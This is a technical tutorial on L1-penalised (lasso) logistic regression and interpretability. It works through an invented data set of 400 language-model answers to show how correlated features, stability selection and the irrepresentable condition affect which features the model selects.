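# L1-Penalised Logistic Regression as an Interpretable Model: Stability Selection and Correlated Features

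## Logistic regression, sparsity and the claim to be interpretable

Logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes/no outcome, such as whether a borrower repays a loan or a patient has a disease, from a set of measured inputs, or features. It multiplies each feature by a number, its coefficient, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability. People in medicine, banking and biology have relied on it for decades, partly because anyone can look at the coefficients. Lipton (2016) noted in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the credit-scoring company FICO trains its models using logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason.

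Many data sets now have hundreds or thousands of features, and a table of a thousand coefficients is too long to interpret. A common remedy is an L1 penalty, which penalises the absolute size of the coefficients and sets most of them to exactly zero. People tend to read the features with non-zero coefficients, called the selected set, as an account of what drives the outcome. But when features are correlated, chance variation in the sample can determine which of them are selected. Stability selection is meant to filter out this variation by refitting the model on many subsamples and counting how often each feature is selected, but correlated features cause problems for it too.

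### Odds, log-odds and coefficients

If an outcome has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 gives odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The University of Edinburgh's teaching text *Binary logistic regression* converts the racing odds "3 to 1 against" into a probability of 0.25.

The reason for the detour through odds is that a weighted sum of features can come out as any number, negative ones included, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. Odds have no upper limit, which removes half of the problem. The logarithm of the odds has no lower limit either. Logistic regression therefore sets the log-odds equal to the weighted sum:

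log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

The x's are the features, the β's are their coefficients, and β₀ is an intercept that sets the baseline. If we call the right-hand side the score, then p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)).

Raising x₁ by one unit while holding the other features fixed changes the log-odds by β₁ and multiplies the odds by e^β₁, the odds ratio. Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026), who use such models in *SeqMaestro* to find patterns in DNA and RNA sequences, note that adding 0.7 to the score about doubles the odds and adding 1.4 about quadruples them. Doubling the odds raises a probability of 50% to 67%, but one of 95% only to 97%. In *Dementia Through Different Eyes* (2025), a study of how people and language models judge whether a text suggests dementia, the coefficient for disfluencies was 2.16, so their presence makes the odds of a "Dementia" label almost nine times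 as high (e^2.16 ≈ 8.7), other features being equal.

The size of a coefficient depends on the units of its feature. Measuring an answer's length in thousands of words instead of words multiplies its coefficient by a thousand without changing the predictions. Analysts therefore usually standardise each feature first, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every coefficient gives the change in log-odds per standard deviation of its feature. Standardising matters more with an L1 penalty, which penalises the size of a coefficient regardless of its units.

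The fitted coefficients minimise the log-loss. The loss for each observation is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, and the log-loss is the average of these values. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1, 0.693 when it is 0.5 and 4.6 when it is 0.01, so confident errors raise the average most.

### An invented data set

This example uses invented data, with counts small enough to check by hand. The data consist of 400 answers by a language model, 200 correct and 200 wrong. Each answer has three features, coded +1 or −1, and each feature is +1 in exactly half of the answers. Each feature therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and needs no standardising. A feature "matches" correctness when it is +1 on a correct answer or −1 on a wrong one.

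| Feature | +1 means | Matches correctness in | Correlation with correctness | Odds ratio, +1 against −1 | Log-loss with this feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | the answer is long | 300 of 400 | 0.50 | 9.0 | 0.562 |
| S | it has many reasoning steps | 298 of 400 | 0.49 | 8.5 | 0.568 |
| C | it contains a check | 280 of 400 | 0.40 | 5.4 | 0.611 |

Of the 200 long answers, 150 are correct, so the odds of a correct answer are 3. Of the 200 short answers, 50 are correct, so the odds are 1/3. The odds ratio is 9. The coefficient on L is log 3, or 1.10, which is half of log 9 because going from −1 to +1 is a step of two units.

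Two features are correlated when the value of one helps in guessing the value of the other. The usual measure, Pearson's coefficient, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. For balanced features coded +1 and −1, it is the share of cases in which the two agree minus the share in which they disagree. L and S agree in 386 answers and differ in 14, so their correlation is (386 − 14)/400 = 0.93. Correctness matches L in 8 of those 14 answers and S in the other 6, which accounts for the whole difference between L's 300 matches and S's 298. C is uncorrelated with both L and S. Half of the long answers contain a check, and so do half of the short ones.

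Strong correlation like that between L and S, where one feature can nearly be computed from the others, is called collinearity. It is very common and arises in ordinary data sets. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (Sharma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a data set on superconductors with 81 features. Eighty of them are summaries of eight physical quantities, with ten summaries (mean, weighted mean, range and so on) for each quantity. The ten summaries are correlated because they describe the same quantity.

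A feature's coefficient can depend on which other features are in the model, even when the features are uncorrelated. With no penalty, fitting L and C together rather than separately raises L's coefficient from 1.10 to 1.57 and C's from 0.85 to 1.37, although L and C are uncorrelated. This happens because the odds ratio for a pooled population is not generally an average of the odds ratios in its subgroups. *Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually-randomised trials* (2021) gives an example. In one group of patients, 9 of 10 die under the intervention and 5 of 10 under control; in another, 5 of 10 and 1 of 10 die. The odds ratio is 9 in each group, but pooling the groups gives 14 deaths in 20 against 6 in 20, an odds ratio of 5.4. The size of a feature's coefficient is therefore not comparable between models with different selected sets.

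### Why a short list looks readable

Rudin (2018) made the best-known case for short models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argued for using models that people can read, instead of training a model too complicated to follow and then fitting a second one to explain it. For structured data, she considered sparsity, meaning few features, a useful measure of readability because people can handle at most seven items at once, give or take two. She also argued that a readable model need not be less accurate. In her work on electrical grid failures in New York City, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed data set, and the most accurate predictors were sparse models with meaningful features.

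The argument persists in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025), which recommends the lasso (linear regression with an L1 penalty) on the grounds that a small subset of features makes a model's reasoning easier to track. Saveliev and colleagues make the much stronger claim that a reader can learn from such a model's coefficients which features are important, whether each one raises or lowers the score, and how strongly.

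Lipton had already objected that "interpretable" covers several different properties. One is simulatability, which means a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. Another is decomposability, which means each part of the model, including each coefficient, has an intuitive meaning of its own. A short list of features helps with simulatability, but opinions differ on decomposability. Billa et al. (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, attribute decomposability to linear models because the sign and magnitude of a weight directly indicate a feature's contribution. Lipton's counterexample is that the association between flu and vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. If so, a coefficient's meaning depends on which other features are in the model, and an L1 penalty changes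 which ones are.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Participants saw the same apartments and predictions, but the model had either two features or eight, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. People who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients were best at guessing what it would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people with an eight-feature black box. In the first two experiments, participants who could see the coefficients were worse at correcting a badly inflated price for an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. That gap essentially disappeared in a later experiment when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, which fits the researchers'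 suspicion of information overload.

The participants were lay people pricing apartments, so trained analysts might do better. Still, the benefit of using few features looks narrow. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) likewise found no evidence that the number of features shown affects people's ability to identify the more accurate model.

Scientists have a different complaint. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning*, argue that researchers who search for equations in data tend to conflate sparsity with interpretability, whereas physical scientists want the mechanism. A short equation doesn't provide one if its terms have no known physical meaning. Sharma and colleagues say that weights can be interpreted physically only if they barely change when one draws a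 fresh sample from the same source, and if their signs and sizes make sense, so that similar features get similar weights. Collinearity can undermine both conditions. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) similarly recommends checking the stability of a sparse model's parameters before interpreting them.

Rudin and Lipton differ more in tone than in substance. Rudin used "explanation" to mean an account of how a model works, as opposed to how the world works. A model with five coefficients is hard to improve on for that purpose, since the coefficients are the model. But it is a mistake to assume, without further argument, that the same five features explain the outcome.

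### What a selected feature can mean

Suppose an L1 penalty has kept L and dropped S. Someone who reports this may mean that L helps to predict correctness, that L is associated with correctness among answers that are alike in the other features, or that longer answers are correct because they are longer. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish such readings by asking what it would take for the feature to be irrelevant under each one.

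On the predictive reading, a feature is irrelevant if the best achievable loss is the same without it. Whether it is irrelevant therefore depends on which other features the model has. L alone lowers the log-loss on the 400 answers from 0.693, the value with no features, to 0.562, but adding L to a model that already has S lowers it only from 0.568 to 0.560. Adding C to a model with L lowers it from 0.562 to 0.443.

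A feature can even help prediction while having no relation to the outcome by itself. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes a disease marker whose baseline differs between the sexes. Sex is unrelated to the disease, but a model that subtracts the sex-specific baseline diagnoses better. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simpler example with a signal s, a disturbance d and two features, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d. The perfect prediction is x₁ − x₂, with coefficients 1 and −1. The two features are equally important if judged by coefficient size, although x₂ contains only the disturbance.

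Under the conditional-association reading, a feature is relevant if it carries information about the outcome once all the others are known. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, in the scikit-learn documentation, likewise defines a coefficient as the relation between a feature and the outcome with the other features held constant. The suppressor x₂ is therefore relevant, because it is informative once x₁ is known. For L, the relevant comparison is between answers with the same S. Correctness matches S in 292 of 386 answers (76%) where L agrees with S, and in 6 of 14 (43%) where L disagrees. L and correctness are therefore conditionally associated, but the evidence depends on the 14 answers where L and S disagree. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) warns more generally that reading a coefficient with the other features held constant assumes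 the features are uncorrelated.

According to Raskutti and colleagues, the lasso recovers conditional association given enough data, a correctly specified linear model and the irrepresentable condition. This condition limits how well the relevant features may predict noise features, which are those with no effect once the relevant ones are known. When the model's form is wrong, the features the lasso selects may not be the ones conditionally associated with the outcome. Suppose x₁ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and both x₂ and the outcome equal x₁². Anyone who knows x₁ learns nothing from x₂, yet a linear model needs x₂ because it can't square x₁. Exact duplicates cause a different problem. If x₂ = x₁, each feature is irrelevant given the other, and a model that drops both for that reason loses all their information.

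Under the causal reading, a feature matters if changing it would change the outcome. A selected set can rightly omit a cause. If x affects the outcome only through an intermediate step m, and m is among the features, x has no conditional association with the outcome and a well-behaved penalty drops it. Selected features can also be causally misleading. Lipton describes a model of pneumonia deaths that gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The prediction was right because these patients received more aggressive treatment, but a hospital that used the model for triage would have taken that treatment away.

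Researchers differ in how far they interpret the coefficients. *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (2026) uses logistic regression with a different penalty, L2, and treats its coefficients only as conditional associations. *Dementia Through Different Eyes* allows, with caution, that coefficients can roughly approximate causal effects when the model includes the relevant confounders, meaning factors that influence both the feature and the outcome. The causal interpretation depends almost entirely on that condition. The fitting procedure does not test it, and a penalty that removes features can remove a confounder.

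For L, the causal claim would be that asking for longer answers yields more correct ones. The 400 answers can't test this, because familiar topics may draw answers that are both longer and more accurate, in which case padding an answer would not make it more likely to be correct. Raskutti and colleagues prove that when an experimenter assigns a feature at random, it has no association with the outcome exactly when it has no causal effect on it, so an experiment that randomised answer length could test the claim.

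## How a larger L1 penalty leaves fewer features

Logistic regression without a penalty almost never sets a coefficient to exactly zero, because in any finite sample even an irrelevant feature is slightly associated with the outcome by chance, and fitting that association lowers the log-loss a little. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, proposed the L1 penalty, hoping to combine the readability of subset selection with the stability of ridge regression. Subset selection drops some features, which makes the model easier to read, but a small change in the data can produce a very different model. Ridge regression penalises squared coefficients, which is more stable but drops no features. Tibshirani's method, the lasso ("least absolute shrinkage and selection operator"), limits the sum of the absolute coefficients instead. He introduced it for linear regression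 and also tried it on a logistic regression with 83 observations of kyphosis, a curvature of the spine. The set of features the lasso selects has turned out to be a good deal less stable than he hoped.

### Why coefficients become exactly zero

L1-penalised logistic regression chooses the coefficients that minimise

average log-loss + λ ( |β₁| + |β₂| + … + |βₖ| )

The analyst sets λ and normally leaves the intercept unpenalised. Tibshirani's version instead caps the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. It has the same solutions, since each cap low enough to constrain the fit corresponds to some value of λ.

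To see what the penalty does, we need the slope of the log-loss. For one observation with outcome y (1 or 0) and score s, the loss is log(1 + eˢ) − ys. Its slope in s is p − y, the predicted probability minus the outcome. The score changes by xⱼ for each unit of βⱼ, so the slope of the average log-loss in βⱼ is −gⱼ, where

gⱼ = average of xⱼ (y − p)

The difference y − p is the residual, so gⱼ is the average product of feature j and the residual. It measures how much feature j could still improve the current predictions.

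Now take a feature whose coefficient is zero and raise the coefficient by a tiny amount t. The log-loss falls by about gⱼt and the penalty rises by λt. The change pays only if gⱼ is greater than λ. A tiny negative coefficient pays only if gⱼ is less than −λ. At the minimum, then:

- a feature with a positive coefficient has gⱼ = λ;
- a feature with a negative coefficient has gⱼ = −λ;
- a feature with a coefficient of zero has gⱼ somewhere between −λ and λ.

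Because the objective is convex, any coefficients that meet these conditions for every feature, with an intercept that makes the residuals average zero, are a solution.

A feature therefore stays out of the model for a whole range of values of gⱼ, and a larger λ widens the range. An L2 penalty, (λ/2) times the sum of the squared coefficients, has no such range. Raising a coefficient from zero to t adds λt²/2 to the penalty, which is less than the gain gⱼt for small enough t unless gⱼ is zero. The condition becomes gⱼ = λβⱼ, so a coefficient is zero only if gⱼ is exactly zero. Tibshirani drew the same contrast with two coefficients. A cap on the sum of their absolute values confines them to a square standing on one corner, and the best fit inside it often lies at a corner, where one coefficient is zero. A cap on the sum of their squares confines them to a circle, which has no corners, so the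 best fit rarely has a coefficient of zero.

### The path for the 400 answers

Half of the 400 invented answers are correct, so a model with no features predicts 0.5 for every answer. The residual is +0.5 for each correct answer and −0.5 for each incorrect one. L (the answer is long) matches correctness in 300 answers, so the average product of L and the residual is 0.5 × (300 − 100)/400 = 0.25. C (the answer contains a check) matches correctness in 280 answers, so its average product is 0.5 × (280 − 120)/400 = 0.20. S, the near-copy of L, is left out for now.

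Both coefficients are zero when λ is above 0.25, and L enters the model as λ falls below that value. Once L has a coefficient b, the model predicts the same probability p of a match for every answer, and L's average product with the residual is 0.75 − p. Setting this equal to λ gives p = 0.75 − λ, so b is the log-odds of 0.75 − λ. With L alone in the model, b is 0.201 at λ = 0.20, 0.619 at λ = 0.10 and 1.099 at λ = 0, the unpenalised value.

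C enters the model when λ falls to 0.20. C is uncorrelated with L, so changing L's coefficient leaves C's average product with the residual at 0.20. When features are correlated, each new coefficient changes the λ at which the others enter.

| λ | L, alone in the model | L, with C available | C, with L available | Log-loss with L and C available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
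| 0.20 | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0 | 0.648 |
| 0.15 | 0.405 | 0.410 | 0.209 | 0.575 |
| 0.10 | 0.619 | 0.650 | 0.449 | 0.515 |
| 0.05 | 0.847 | 0.968 | 0.767 | 0.469 |
| 0 | 1.099 | 1.573 | 1.372 | 0.443 |

The regularisation path is the set of coefficients traced like this as λ falls from the value at which all are zero. An L2 penalty gives a very different path. With L as the only feature, λ = 0.25 under this penalty gives L a coefficient of 0.505, and even λ = 10 leaves it at 0.024.

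The order in which features enter matches the size of the correlations in this example only because L and C are uncorrelated, so it is not a reliable ranking of importance in general. Tibshirani pointed out that a lasso coefficient can even get larger as the penalty gets stronger.

### How software computes the path

L1-penalised logistic regression is usually fitted by coordinate descent, which adjusts one coefficient at a time while holding the others fixed. *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2010) describes the method for the R package glmnet. At a given λ, the program replaces the log-loss with a quadratic approximation around the current coefficients, then cycles through the features. For feature j it computes gⱼ + hⱼβⱼ, where gⱼ is the negative gradient of the approximate loss with respect to βⱼ and hⱼ is the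 average of xⱼ²p(1 − p). It then moves the result towards zero by λ, stopping at zero if the move would cross it, which is called soft-thresholding. Dividing by hⱼ gives the new coefficient. When the coefficients stop changing, the program updates the approximation and repeats.

In the example with λ = 0.10, starting from zero makes every p equal to 0.5, so h is 0.25 for both features. The first update gives coefficients of (0.25 − 0.10)/0.25 = 0.60 for L and (0.20 − 0.10)/0.25 = 0.40 for C. Updating the approximation once gives 0.649 and 0.448, and the values then settle at the 0.650 and 0.449 in the table.

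Friedman and colleagues start at the smallest λ for which every coefficient is zero, which is the largest |gⱼ| in the model with no features. They typically step down through 100 values, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, to a thousandth of the starting value. Each solution is the starting point for the next, and the program spends most of its time on features that already have non-zero coefficients. When there are far more features than observations, the path has to stop before λ = 0, because without a penalty the model could fit every outcome perfectly and the coefficients would grow without limit.

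On 11,314 newsgroup messages with 777,811 features, glmnet took two minutes to fit the whole regularisation path, while a competing program took three and a half hours. Stability selection depends on this speed because it repeats the fit on many subsamples.

### Units and the `C` parameter

A feature enters the model when its average product with the residual reaches λ, so its units matter. If L is coded as 0 and 1 instead of −1 and +1, it carries the same information, but its average product with the residual drops to 0.125. C now enters first, at 0.20, and a λ of 0.15 gives a model that contains C and omits L, the stronger feature. Standardising every feature prevents this. It is also a choice to penalise one standard deviation of each feature equally, which is a sensible default.

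Software packages also express the penalty differently. *LogisticRegression* in the Python library scikit-learn has long taken a parameter `C` (unrelated to the feature C), which is the inverse of the penalty's strength. It converts to λ = 1/(`C` × n), where n is the number of observations. From version 1.10, scikit-learn replaces `C` with `alpha`, equal to 1/`C`, so that λ = `alpha`/n. With 400 answers, the default `C` of 1 corresponds to λ = 0.0025, and L enters at `C` = 0.01. The default penalty is L2, so getting zeros requires setting `l1_ratio` to 1.

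λ depends on n as well as `C`. With `C` = 1, λ is 0.0025 on all of the answers and 0.005 on 200 of them, so an analyst who refits the model on half of the data without changing `C` doubles the penalty.

### Choosing λ by prediction

Most analysts choose λ by cross-validation. They split the data into K parts, often ten. For each part, they fit the path on the other parts and compute the log-loss on the part left out at each λ. They then choose the λ with the lowest average loss across the K parts.

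Choosing λ by predictive performance is reasonable when the goal is prediction, but the chosen λ tends to let in noise features. A λ large enough to keep them out also shrinks the coefficients of the relevant features too much.

In the example of 400 answers, a λ large enough to keep out irrelevant features makes predictions worse. Suppose the analyst also records 1,000 features unrelated to correctness, each +1 or −1 at random. With L and C in the model, the average product of one such feature with the residual varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.02. At λ = 0.08, four standard deviations from zero, probably none of the 1,000 enters the model. But L's coefficient is then only 0.76, compared with 1.57 without a penalty, and the log-loss from L and C is 0.495. Lowering λ to 0.05 reduces that log-loss to 0.469. About ten noise features enter, but their coefficients are so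 small that they add only around 0.002 to the log-loss on new answers, so the smaller λ clearly predicts better. By the same rough arithmetic, the best predictions come from a λ between 0.04 and 0.05, where the model includes between ten and forty noise features along with L and C.

In one of Tibshirani's simulations, three of eight features affected the outcome and each data set had 20 observations. With λ chosen by a formula that approximates cross-validation, the lasso selected all three relevant features 95.5% of the time, but it selected only those three 2.5% of the time. Subset selection found the exact set more often (24%) but missed at least one relevant feature almost half of the time. So for a λ chosen this way, exclusion is better evidence that a feature is irrelevant than selection is that it is relevant, at least when the relevant features are strong and only moderately correlated,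 as they were here.

A popular adjustment is the one-standard-error rule. The analyst divides the standard deviation of the K losses at the best λ by √K to get a standard error, then picks the largest λ whose average loss is within one standard error of the lowest. The reasoning is that the data can't reliably distinguish these models, so the analyst may as well use the one with the fewest features. *The One Standard Error Rule for Model Selection* (2021) tested the rule in linear regression. The rule usually selected features better than plain cross-validation did, but often predicted worse. The standard error itself was unreliable, in some settings 50–100% too high or too low, partly because the K fits share most of their data and their errors are not independent. The rule is best seen as a convenient way to choose a larger λ, and there is no deep justification for using exactly one standard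 error.

How much accuracy a short list costs varies enormously between data sets. Raff and Holt (2026), in *Simpler Methods Work Better for L1 Penalized Logistic Models and Large Datasets*, compared programs for fitting L1-penalised logistic regression, which they use to detect malware. They complained that earlier comparisons used penalties so strong that only about 100 features out of millions survived, and they reported both the number of selected features and the accuracy on test data. These are their results for the program Liblinear at two settings of `C`:

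| Data set | Features available | Selected at `C` = 0.01 | Accuracy | Selected at `C` = 1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| webspam | 16,609,143 | 50 | 92.5% | 1,597 | 99.0% |
| URL | 3,231,961 | 155 | 96.8% | 3,056 | 98.3% |
| kdda | 20,216,830 | 4,002 | 88.7% | 760,537 | 89.3% |
| kdd12 | 54,686,452 | 2,654 | 95.6% | 342,325 | 95.6% |
| avazu-app | 1,000,000 | 663 | 99.7% | 10,209 | 98.3% |

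On webspam the stronger penalty cuts accuracy by 6.5 percentage points, which many users would not accept. On kdda the weaker penalty selects 190 times as many features for a gain of 0.6 points, and on kdd12 it selects 129 times as many for no gain. On avazu-app the weaker penalty selects more features and is less accurate. Raff and Holt note that `C` of 1 or more gives the best accuracy in most cases, which suggests that an analyst who tunes for accuracy will usually end up with thousands of features. Even the shortest list in the table has 50 features, well beyond the seven or so items that Rudin thought a person could handle at once.

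The number of features also depends on the program. On webspam at `C` = 1, Liblinear stopped with 1,597 features and another program, OWL-QN, with 6,070, although both were minimising the same objective on the same data. Each program has its own criterion for stopping near the minimum, and an approximate solution can contain many tiny coefficients that would be zero in an exact one. Reports of a selected set should therefore include the program and its tolerance.

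### Shrinkage bias and refitting

The coefficients that remain nonzero are too small. With L alone and λ = 0.10, the model's odds of a correct answer are 3.4 times as high for long answers as for short ones, compared with 9 times as high in the data. A penalised coefficient can still be converted into an odds ratio as in the first section, but the result depends on the penalty as well as the data.

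Tibshirani showed that, in linear regression with uncorrelated, standardised features, the lasso moves every coefficient towards zero by the same amount, while ridge regression multiplies every coefficient by the same factor. The amount under the lasso does not depend on the coefficient's size because the slope of the penalty is λ everywhere except at zero.

The usual remedy is to select features with the L1 penalty and then refit an ordinary logistic regression on those features. In the example, this restores the coefficients to 1.57 for L and 1.37 for C. A later glmnet paper, *Elastic Net Regularization Paths for All Generalized Linear Models*, adds a simplified relaxed lasso, which blends the penalised and refitted coefficients.

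Refitting also removes the shrinkage from the selected noise features, which got in because they happened to agree with the outcome in this sample. In the example with 1,000 noise features and λ = 0.05, a typical selected noise feature has a penalised coefficient of about 0.03. After refitting, the coefficient is above 0.3, which makes the odds of a correct answer look about twice as high when the feature is +1 as when it is −1. Standard errors and p-values from the refit will make such a feature look convincing, because their formulas treat the selected set as fixed in advance. Refitting on data not used for selection avoids this, but leaves a smaller sample for each step.

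Another approach is to use a penalty that levels off for large coefficients. SCAD and MCP, two well-known examples, start with the same slope as the L1 penalty, so they still set some coefficients to zero, but they don't shrink large ones. Yüzbaşı (2026), in *The Lambert Penalty*, proposes another and compares it with SCAD, MCP and the lasso in simulated linear regressions. MCP was often better at finding the right features, but the lasso and its convex relatives, ridge regression and the elastic net, stayed competitive when effects were weak or features were strongly correlated.

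## What correlated features do to a single fit

The path for L and C was easy to follow because the two features are uncorrelated. Once S, the near-copy of L, is back in the data, the selected set depends on a few answers. The more serious problem is that correlation can also bring a noise feature into the model and keep it there however large the sample gets.

### Duplicates and near-duplicates

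Suppose a data set contains the same feature twice, so that x₂ = x₁. The score then depends only on the sum β₁ + β₂, and so does the penalty, as long as the two coefficients don't have opposite signs. Coefficients of 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.2 and 0.8 all give the same objective, so the data provide no basis for choosing among them.

The software determines which split the analyst sees. Coordinate descent adjusts the first column until its average product with the residual equals λ. The duplicate then has the same average product, so soft-thresholding leaves its coefficient at zero. Swapping the two columns makes the algorithm select the other copy. An L2 penalty has no such tie, since for a given total the sum of squares is smallest when the two coefficients are equal.

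L matches correctness slightly more often than S does. On its own, S would enter the model at λ = 0.245, just below the 0.25 at which L enters. With L already in the model, S stays out until λ falls to about 0.179.

The 14 answers where L and S disagree determine that number. While L is in the model and S is not, the model's average predicted probability that correctness matches L is 0.75 − λ. (C is uncorrelated with both, so it doesn't affect the calculation.) Correctness matches L in 8 of the 14 answers, or 57%. While the prediction is below 57%, it is too low for these answers, and a positive coefficient on S would lower it further. Once the prediction passes 57%, it is too high, and a positive coefficient on S can help by lowering it. Setting 0.75 − λ equal to 8/14 gives λ ≈ 0.179.

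If correctness had matched L in 10 of the 14 answers, with L's total still at 300, S would not have entered the model until λ fell to 0.036. If two of L's 8 matches had been mismatches, S would have entered first and L only at λ = 0.179. An 8–6 split is no evidence that L is the better feature, since 14 tosses of a fair coin come out at least that uneven 79% of the time.

Someone who fits the model at λ = 0.20 would therefore find that length matters and the number of steps doesn't, even though using S in place of L costs 2 correct predictions in 400. A smaller λ lets both features in, but not on equal terms. These are the coefficients with C left out:

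| λ | L | S |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.201 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.349 | 0.061 |
| 0.10 | 0.460 | 0.172 |
| 0.05 | 0.579 | 0.291 |
| 0 | 0.711 | 0.423 |

Once S enters the model, the gap between the two coefficients stays at log(8/6) ≈ 0.288. At λ = 0.10, L looks nearly three times as important as S, but only the same 14 answers support this.

*Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (Nouraie, Smith and Muller, 2025) describes the lasso as tending to select one of two highly correlated features at random. The randomness comes from which answers were sampled, which is why L and S can change places from one subsample to the next. The fit is deterministic, apart from arbitrary tie-breaking between exact duplicates.

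### When a noise feature gets in

If L really were the better feature, a large enough sample would show it. *Stability selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2010) illustrates the second problem with a simulated linear regression on 200 observations and 200 features. Only features 1 and 2 affected the response, each with a coefficient of 1, and they were uncorrelated with each other. Feature 3 had a correlation of ρ with each of them. When ρ is above 0.5, the lasso always selects feature 3 as well.

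To see why, suppose that the lasso has selected exactly the relevant features, and take λ as multiplying a penalty added to half the average squared error. As in the logistic case, the average product of each relevant feature with the residual is λ if its coefficient is positive and −λ if it is negative. Now use ordinary linear regression to predict the noise feature from the relevant features, and call the resulting coefficients a₁, a₂ and so on. Whatever part of the noise feature this regression can't predict is, in a large sample, unrelated to the residual. The noise feature's average product with the residual is therefore

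λ (a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + …)

where each s is +1 or −1, the sign of the relevant feature's coefficient. The noise feature stays out only if this product lies between −λ and λ. Since λ appears on both sides, it cancels, and the requirement is

| a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … | < 1

for every noise feature. This is the irrepresentable condition. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, gave it that name and proved that it is sufficient and almost necessary. If the sum stays below 1 by some fixed margin, the probability that the lasso finds the right features with the right signs approaches 1 as the sample grows. If the sum exceeds 1, that probability does not approach 1, even if the analyst could somehow choose the best λ for each sample. "Almost" refers to the borderline case where the sum equals 1. Meinshausen and Bühlmann had an equivalent condition in *High-dimensional graphs and variable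 selection with the Lasso*, and Zou published another version the same year.

In the simulated example a₁ and a₂ both equal ρ, so the condition is 2ρ < 1. These are the lasso's coefficients with an unlimited sample, for one value of ρ on each side of the limit:

| λ | ρ = 0.4: features 1 and 2 (each) | ρ = 0.4: feature 3 | ρ = 0.6: features 1 and 2 (each) | ρ = 0.6: feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
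| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With ρ = 0.6, the noise feature enters first, at λ = 1.2, and is the only feature in the model until the relevant features enter at λ = 0.7. As λ decreases further, the noise feature's coefficient shrinks in proportion to λ and reaches zero only at λ = 0, so no positive λ selects exactly the relevant features.

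The sum in the condition is the total coefficient on features 1 and 2 that one unit on feature 3 can replace. Here that is 0.6 units on each, or 1.2 in total, so an L1 penalty favours the substitution because it reduces the total absolute coefficient from 1.2 to 1. Zhao and Yu give much the same explanation, that the lasso shrinks the relevant coefficients too much and the noise feature makes up for some of the shrinkage. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's remedy, the randomised lasso, penalises each feature by a randomly varying amount.

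Whether a noise feature enters the fit depends on the signs of the true coefficients as well as on the correlations. In another simulation, with 1,000 observations, Zhao and Yu built a noise feature as ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ plus an independent part, and kept the correlations the same while changing the coefficients of x₁ and x₂. When the coefficients were 2 and 3, the two ⅔ weights added up to 4/3, and the noise feature entered first and never left. When they were −2 and 3, the opposite signs made the weights cancel, and a suitable λ kept the noise feature out.

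The condition is hard to check because it depends on which features are relevant and the sign of each one's coefficient, which is what the analyst is using the lasso to find out.

### How often the condition holds

Zhao and Yu show that the condition always holds if there are only two features, or only one relevant feature, provided no two features are perfectly correlated. So if L were relevant and S were pure noise, an L1-penalised linear regression on a large enough sample would exclude S. However, the sum would be 0.93, only 0.07 below the condition's limit.

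When the margin is small, finding the right set takes a lot of data. Zhao and Yu generated 100 random designs with 100 observations, 32 features and 5 relevant features, and simulated 1,000 outcomes for each. The right set nearly always appeared somewhere on the path when the margin was above 0.2, and almost never did when it was below −0.3. The success rate rose steeply around a margin of zero, so the condition is a fairly good guide to whether the path contains the right set, even at this modest sample size.

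The condition also holds whenever every correlation between features is smaller than 1/(2q − 1), where q is the number of relevant features. This limit is 0.33 for two relevant features and 0.05 for ten, which few data sets would meet. Low correlations on average are not enough. *Specification LASSO and a Flexible Characteristics-Based Asset Pricing Model* (2026) examines 102 firm characteristics. Their 5,151 pairwise correlations have a median of 0.0003, and 90% lie between −0.16 and 0.19. Because 5% are above 0.19, the bound can guarantee the condition for at most three relevant features. The paper notes that such summaries don't verify the condition.

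The condition often holds even when the bound fails. Zhao and Yu roughly estimated how often it holds by drawing random correlation matrices and giving every relevant feature a positive effect. With 32 features, it held in 83% of matrices when 4 features were relevant and in 1.3% when 16 were. With 256 features, it held in 19.5% when 32 were relevant and never when 64 were. These percentages don't carry over to any particular field, because the choice of random matrices is arbitrary. The evidence for genomics is more direct. *Bad estimation, good prediction* (Bratsberg, Thoresen and Goeman, 2025) cites work by Wang and others on three kinds of molecular data and three types of cancer, in which the condition often failed even when only a few features were truly relevant.

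### The version for logistic regression

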